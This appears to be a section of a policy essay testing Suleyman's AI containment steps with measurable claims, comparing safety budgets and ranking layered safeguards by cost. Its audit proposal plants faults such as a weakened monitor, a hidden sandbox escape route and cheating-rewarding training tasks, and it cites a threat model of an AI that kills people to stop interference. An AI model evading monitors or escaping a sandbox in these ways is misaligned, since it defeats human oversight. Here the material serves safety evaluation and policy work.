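A safety case covers one system or one training run, so the wider steps on Suleyman's list need separate claims, each with a measure, a threshold and a date. Suleyman did not propose the numbers below, and other people might reasonably choose different ones.

| Step | Claim | Measure | Threshold | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits | Outside auditors find serious faults in a developer's safeguards | Share of 100 planted faults that auditors find | 80 percent | End of 2027 |
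| Choke points | Chip controls keep Chinese developers well behind | Time by which the best Chinese model trails the best American one | 12 months | Every quarter to the end of 2027 |
| Movements | Pressure from constituents wins votes for AI safety laws | Extra "yes" votes in districts randomly chosen for a campaign | 5 percentage points | End of 2028 |

Outsiders have to be able to check the measure. OpenAI has recently suggested using perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, to set limits on AI capabilities, and asking developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before they cross each limit. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's published scores come from its internal code, so nobody else can verify them. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Although a perplexity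 threshold would be precise, it would be a poor test for now.

It is hard to know what an audit missed. If a separate team plants faults beforehand, it can check the auditors' findings against a full list of those faults. The team might weaken a monitor, hide a route out of a sandbox or add training tasks that reward cheating. If the auditors found 16 out of 20 faults, their true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56 to 94 percent. Finding 80 out of 100 would narrow the range to about 71 to 87 percent. The test would not cover faults that neither the auditors nor the team could imagine.

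OpenAI's current program could be a place to try this. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. A team of six from Apollo will work inside the company for four months and examine the four claims about subversion, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Mowshowitz explains in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavorable, and that Apollo can tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions.

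Mowshowitz also points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. A company could therefore pass all four while breaking its promises. An audit that only finds faults isn't a barrier either, so a second claim should be that the developer delays every run or release in which auditors report a serious fault it hasn't fixed, and one unexplained exception would refute this claim.

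The choke-point claim can already be roughly scored. Twelve months is a modest threshold, since major legislation typically takes years. In January 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. On that estimate, the claim fails. It would have passed on average with a six-month threshold, so people should agree on the threshold before they look at the data. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed by even less, about three months on average according to an Epoch estimate from October 2025.

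More recent scores show that a gap remains, but not how many months it represents. In September 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis gave the leading model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, a score of 58 on its Intelligence Index. Xiaomi reported 46.3 on the same index for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which it presented as the leading open-weight model. To convert this difference of about 12 points into months, we would need to know when an American model first scored 46 on the same version of the index.

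Even an accurate measure of the gap wouldn't show what export controls had achieved. American companies also have more money to spend on computing and a head start in research, which could keep them ahead without any controls. Other things shrink the gap, including smuggled chips, chips rented in other countries, and training on the outputs of American models. A small gap might mean that the controls had failed, or that the gap would have been even smaller without them. The open-weight figure is a particularly poor guide, because some open-weight developers are American or European and can buy all the chips they can afford.

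Some evidence suggests that the controls matter. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. To estimate how much the controls matter, researchers could compare what Chinese buyers pay for restricted chips with prices elsewhere, since a large difference would show that the chips were scarce. They could also study what happened after the United States changed its rules on which chips Nvidia could sell to China, as it did several times in 2025. The results would be hard to interpret, however, because chips take months to affect a finished model and companies that expect a ban buy them early.

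Political scientists have run experiments on part of the movements step, which looks like the hardest to test. Bergan and Cole (2015), in *Call Your Legislator*, worked with a Michigan campaign that had constituents phone randomly chosen state legislators about an anti-bullying bill. The calls made a legislator about 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill. A campaign for AI audits could run the same kind of experiment across several states. It would need about 2,000 legislators to reliably detect a 5-point difference.

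If the difference were close to zero, campaigners would have good reason to stop relying on telephone calls. They might still be right that movements work, because a movement can also change who runs for office, what newspapers cover and what engineers are willing to build. Those effects take longer and reach every district at once, so there is no unaffected group for comparison. Suleyman's ninth step depends heavily on such effects, which the experiment would not test.

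## What would the layers cost, and which should come first?

Even if a test showed that outside auditors find most of the faults in a developer's safeguards, someone would still have to decide whether to pay for more auditors or for something else. Suleyman's list of ten steps is little help with that decision, because it includes only one figure for safety spending and no order of priority, except that it moves roughly outward from engineers to the public. The complaint that the steps lack costs and priorities is therefore mostly fair, though it is less fair to some of the other plans.

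### What the plans would spend

Suleyman proposes spending at least 20 percent of research and development budgets on safety, and Bengio, Hinton and colleagues propose at least a third. Harris, Harris and Beall give no cost figures in the 13-page summary of the Gladstone plan, though the full plan runs to 280 pages, according to Gladstone AI (2024). In a reply to the forum post *On the Gladstone Report*, someone writing for the company explained that the plan's numerical thresholds were only examples, because the field was changing so quickly. Even in a fast-changing field, a plan should include a first cost estimate, which can be revised every year.

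The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, gives more prices in its 23 recommendations, published in August 2026, for managing the risks of AI systems that do AI research. Several concern the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government office that evaluates advanced AI.

| Plan | Figure | What it would pay for | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten steps | At least 20 percent of R&D budgets | Safety work | Frontier developers |
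| 2024 consensus paper | At least a third of AI R&D budgets | Safety and ethical use | Large technology companies, public funders |
| IFP | At least $84 million a year | CAISI, with a staff of 184 | Congress |
| IFP | $80 million a year | Early warning of new pathogens | Centers for Disease Control and Prevention |
| IFP | Perhaps tens of millions of dollars | A cluster of AI chips for testing ways to verify agreements | Partly AI companies, by lending or giving hardware |

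Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026) that the four companies planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year. That is about CAISI's proposed annual budget every hour.

The $725 billion is capital spending, and not all of it counts as research, since a data center can train new models or serve customers. Suleyman's safety budget therefore can't be calculated as 20 percent of that figure. For every $100 billion that companies spend on AI research, they would set aside $20 billion for safety under his rule and at least $33 billion under the 2024 paper's. Either sum is more than 200 times what IFP wants for CAISI.

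A share has the advantage of growing with the industry. The same four companies had planned to spend up to $320 billion on AI and data centers in 2025, according to Business Monthly, so a fixed sum that looked generous then would look small now. But a share doesn't determine what the money buys. A developer could meet the target by relabeling work it would have done anyway, such as training a chatbot to give more reliable answers. Neither Suleyman nor Bengio, Hinton and colleagues base their share on an estimate of how much risk the money would remove.

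The main shortage may be skilled people rather than money. Suleyman notes that national budgets for managing new risks are generally at record levels, yet he thinks governments still struggle with unfamiliar threats. IFP estimates that, even on an optimistic count, barely 50 people in the world work on technical ways to verify AI agreements. A sudden increase in that field's funding would not increase the number of experts as quickly.

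### Costs missing from the budgets

The largest cost of some layers would be delay. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that generative AI will raise world output by 7 percent, or $7 trillion a year, over a decade. If the annual gain rises evenly, by $0.7 trillion each year, a measure that delayed the whole process by one year would cost $0.7 trillion in each of the ten years, or $7 trillion in all. Every dollar figure in the table is far smaller.

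A delay could still be worth $7 trillion. Goldman's figures imply a world economy of about $100 trillion. Counting only money, the delay would pay for itself if it made a catastrophe that destroyed a full year's output at least seven percentage points less likely. If the catastrophe also killed millions of people, a much smaller reduction would be enough. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues write that the costs of being unprepared "far outweigh those of premature preparation." That is easy to believe about tests and inspectors, but much harder to establish for a long halt.

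Few measures would delay everything. IFP wants any slowdown to apply only to the most dangerous kinds of automated AI research, with companies moving the freed researchers and chips to safety work and new uses of existing models. Patients might then get most of the medical benefits of today's AI on time, but they might wait longer for a cure that only a more capable system could find. IFP doesn't estimate how often that would happen.

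The burden of surveillance is harder to estimate. According to IFP, a government that wanted to enforce a reliable international limit on AI today would probably need to conduct large-scale inspections or shut data centers down. Better technology could make enforcement less intrusive. A meter on a data center's power supply might show what type of work the chips are doing without revealing any of the data. Inspectors could also rerun a small sample of the work automatically and check that the results match what the operator reported. Spending on this research now could reduce the loss of privacy later, but wouldn't eliminate it, because meters work only in data centers that governments know about, and IFP also wants intelligence agencies to look for hidden ones.

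### Ranking by proportional cuts

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), offer a way to compare spending on different layers. They divide humanity's defenses into prevention, which stops a catastrophe from starting, response, which stops it from becoming global, and resilience, which stops a global catastrophe from killing everyone. The chance p that a particular hazard causes extinction is

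p = c × g × e

Here c is the chance that the hazard gets past prevention, g is the chance that a hazard that gets past prevention also gets past response, and e is the chance that a hazard that gets past both also gets past resilience. Halving any one of the three halves p, so equal proportional cuts reduce p by the same amount whichever layer they apply to. The effect of a cut in percentage points depends on the other two probabilities. For example, lowering c by 0.1 lowers p by 0.1 × g × e, which could be large or close to zero.

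The rule also works for two safeguards inside a company. Suppose a filter misses 50 percent of attacks and a monitor misses 10 percent of the ones that get past the filter, so 5 percent succeed. The developer can cut the filter's miss rate to 40 percent for $100 million, or the monitor's to 5 percent for $200 million. The monitor is the better buy, even though the filter improves by twice as many percentage points for half the money. A better filter would let 4 percent of attacks succeed, which removes 20 percent of the risk. A better monitor would let 2.5 percent succeed, which removes 50 percent. If each $100 million spent on the monitor cuts its miss rate by the same proportion, each removes about 29 percent of the remaining risk.

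Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend asking how many times one can halve each probability. With costs included, the score for a purchase is

score = log₂(old failure rate ÷ new failure rate) ÷ cost

The filter provides about 0.32 halvings per $100 million and the monitor 0.5. These figures depend on invented numbers, but a developer could estimate real ones from tests, as long as it measured the monitor on attacks that had already got past the filter.

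The ranking changes as the easy improvements run out. If the monitor's next halving cost $800 million, that would be only 0.125 halvings per $100 million, and the filter would become the better buy. This is why Cotton-Barratt and colleagues favor spreading money across all the layers only when the total budget is fairly large. With just $200 million, the developer in the example should spend all of it on the monitor.

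A layer that is almost certain to fail may not be worth funding. Once a large asteroid has hit the Earth, a quick response can do little to keep the damage from becoming global, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would instead fund asteroid deflection and secure food supplies. The same may apply to models with published weights. A better filter does little against an attacker who can remove it, but screening orders for synthetic DNA might still work.

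The best layer also depends on the hazard. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues class an engineered pandemic as a cascading risk, which grows in many steps and gives people repeated chances to respond. Their AI example is a system that improves rapidly and unexpectedly, then kills people to stop them from interfering with its goals. Such a system could become a global threat in very few steps and could anticipate people's plans for survival. Money should therefore achieve more against the pandemic if it is spent on response, and more against the hostile AI if it is spent on prevention. Most of Suleyman's steps aim at prevention. IFP's $80 million warning system is a response measure, and it would also help against a natural outbreak.

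### How connections between layers change the order

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that they left out interactions between layers. Their example is a travel restriction that slows a pandemic but also slows research on a treatment. Interactions like this can reverse a ranking of the layers.

Suppose that a shared fault disables both the filter and the monitor 5 percent of the time, and that the earlier miss rates apply the rest of the time. The chance that an attack succeeds is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05, or 9.75 percent. Spending $200 million on the monitor lowers it to about 7.4 percent, and so does halving the chance of the shared fault, perhaps by moving the monitor to a separate computer system. If the move costs $100 million, it achieves the same reduction for half the price. The beta-factor model also supports looking for shared causes of failure before improving individual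 layers.

Dependent steps need a different calculation. Suppose the two measures are a licensing law and an agency to enforce it, each useless without the other. The law has a 50 percent chance of failing to pass, and the agency has a 10 percent chance of being incompetent. The same spending as before would reduce these chances by the same amounts.

| Improvement | Cost | If either measure can stop the harm | If both measures must work |
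|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate from 50 to 40 percent | $100 million | Risk falls by 20 percent | Chance of success rises by 20 percent |
| Failure rate from 10 to 5 percent | $200 million | Risk falls by 50 percent | Chance of success rises by about 6 percent |

The second purchase is better for two barriers, but the first is much better for two dependent steps, because the weakest step limits the whole plan. Suleyman's list mixes barriers with supporting conditions, so no single formula can rank all ten steps.

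Spending on a condition that several barriers depend on can be especially cost-effective. In the earlier example of audits and licenses, a country had an 80 percent chance of having competent inspectors, and both measures failed together 8 percent of the time. Raising that chance to 90 percent would lower the joint failure rate to 4.5 percent. Redesigning the audits so that competent inspectors missed half as many dangerous systems would lower it only to 7.6 percent. Improving the chance of competent inspectors would therefore be the better use of money unless it cost more than about 11 times as much as the redesign.

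### Lead times

Some layers take years to build. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier," a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that becomes necessary (Fortune, 2026). People can support this without wanting a slowdown now, because a government that waits until it needs such tools will probably get them too late.

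Lead time favors safeguards that can be built quickly, but it is also a reason to start slow ones early. Suppose a dangerous capability has a 20 percent chance of arriving in any given year. A safeguard that takes three years to build has a 51 percent chance (0.8³) of being ready first, while one that takes three months has a 95 percent chance. If they cost the same and work equally well, the quick safeguard is worth nearly twice as much on the day the capability arrives. But a government that can afford both should start the slow one immediately, since delaying the quick one by a few months matters less when the danger is still distant.

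The Gladstone plan puts interim safeguards first for a similar reason. Harris, Harris and Beall fear that events could overtake ordinary policymaking before it takes effect.

Defenses can take longer to complete than the time available. IFP estimated in August that Chinese organizations would be able to widely deploy a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos by the end of 2026, which left the United States about four months to prepare. One of the cybersecurity defenses IFP recommends, Operation Patchlight, is a three-year national project to find and fix flaws in widely used software with the help of AI. Each repair would help immediately, but most would come after Chinese organizations could widely deploy such a model.

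### Using the time that choke points buy

Suleyman, quoted by Mitcham and Fuchs, writes that "buying time in an era of hyperevolution is invaluable." But people can easily waste that time. Suppose a dangerous capability is 12 months away, the safeguard against it takes 18 months to build, and chip controls delay the capability by another 12 months. If engineers start now, they finish with six months to spare. If they wait eight months because the controls have made the problem seem less urgent, they finish two months late, so the controls delay the danger by a year but the safeguard still isn't ready when it arrives.

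So a government should compare packages, such as chip controls together with a safety research program that has a budget and a deadline, rather than score chip controls by themselves. The Gladstone plan pairs its early restrictions with work of this kind. IFP presents a longer American lead over China as time for managing risks, and its other recommendations describe how to use that time. Suleyman says choke points give regulators and defensive technologies more time, but he doesn't set a date by which either has to be ready.

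### Reasons to leave a list unranked

A defender of the ten steps could answer that nobody knows enough to rank them. Analysts call this deep uncertainty, meaning experts can't agree on the probabilities or even on what might happen. A precise-looking ranking based on guesses could lead a government to cut the one measure that would have worked.

IFP deals with this uncertainty by screening measures without ranking them. It asks whether a measure:

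- targets only activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harm,
- avoids slowing the spread of existing AI,
- has low costs or other benefits if the feared danger never appears,
- avoids putting careful companies and countries at a disadvantage, and
- avoids creating a regulatory system that someone is likely to misuse.

A companion post, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, presents the results as measures that people are unlikely to regret. This screen favors measures that require little sacrifice, so a pathogen warning system passes easily and a worldwide halt would not. If the danger is as great as Barnett and Scher believe, the most important measure could be one that IFP's screen removes.

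Uncertainty is also some reason to try several things at once. IFP wants a consortium of companies, the military research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation all to work on verification, because each has different expertise and the need is urgent. This is sensible when each attempt costs little compared with the harm from choosing wrongly. Some options can still be ranked despite the uncertainty. The inspectors in the earlier example remained the better buy even if the cost estimates were wrong by a factor of ten.

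Separate budgets are another reason not to rank everything from sandboxes to treaties in a single list. If a disease control agency decided against a warning system, Google DeepMind would not get the money for its safety researchers, so a single ranking would not help most of these organizations decide what to do next. Each could still rank the measures it controls. The organizations do compete for some things, though, including legislators' time and the few people who understand the technology.

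Leaving a list unranked can also hold a coalition together. Campaigners for a treaty, engineers who want more safety research and officials who want chip controls can all support a list of ten steps that includes their own. Some might leave if their step were ranked ninth. That may be reason enough for a popular book not to rank the steps, but the coalition will have to set priorities when it has a budget to divide.

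### Rumelt's objection to lists

In *Good Strategy/Bad Strategy* (2011), the management scholar Richard Rumelt writes that organizations often mistake a long list of things to do for a strategy. He says such lists tend to come from planning meetings where many people suggest what they want done and the group keeps every suggestion. He prefers to concentrate energy and resources on one or a few objectives that will make many others easier to reach.

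McKinsey Quarterly's *The perils of bad strategy* opens with Rumelt's example of Admiral Nelson at Trafalgar in 1805. Nelson had fewer ships than the French and Spanish. Opposing fleets usually stayed in parallel lines and fired at each other, but he split his fleet into two columns and drove them straight into the enemy's line. This put his leading ships in great danger, which he accepted because he judged that the enemy's less-trained gunners would struggle to aim in the heavy swell.

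A review of Rumelt's *Good Strategy, Bad Strategy* on the Effective Altruism Forum summarizes good strategy as a diagnosis of the problem, a guiding policy and a set of coherent actions. Suleyman provides most of this with the containment problem, the narrow path and the tenth step, but he doesn't choose what to give up. He never says which of his ten steps a government should postpone. In the McKinsey interview *Why bad strategy is a 'social contagion'*, Rumelt says that committing to one road is painful because it rules out the possibilities on the other.

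Rumelt's criticism has limits here. Nelson commanded his whole fleet, while nobody commands all the companies, governments and citizens on Suleyman's list. Relying on one objective would also bring back the danger that defense in depth is supposed to reduce. But spending the next $100 million on one layer doesn't mean relying on that layer forever, just as a nuclear plant can repair its worst pump first and still keep the others running.

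There is a strong case for the US government to fund technical expertise first. CAISI's proposed budget is small, and audits, licenses, capability triggers and treaties all need officials who can understand test results. Work on verification and licensing laws should begin at the same time, because both are slow. Further chip controls should come with a plan, with dates, for using the delay they create. A developer would need a different order, and could start by finding the services that several of its safeguards share, as OpenAI's safeguards did in July, since separating them may cost less than building another monitor. A binding treaty would come late in either order because it depends on so much else, but the tools for verifying it would have to be among the first things funded.
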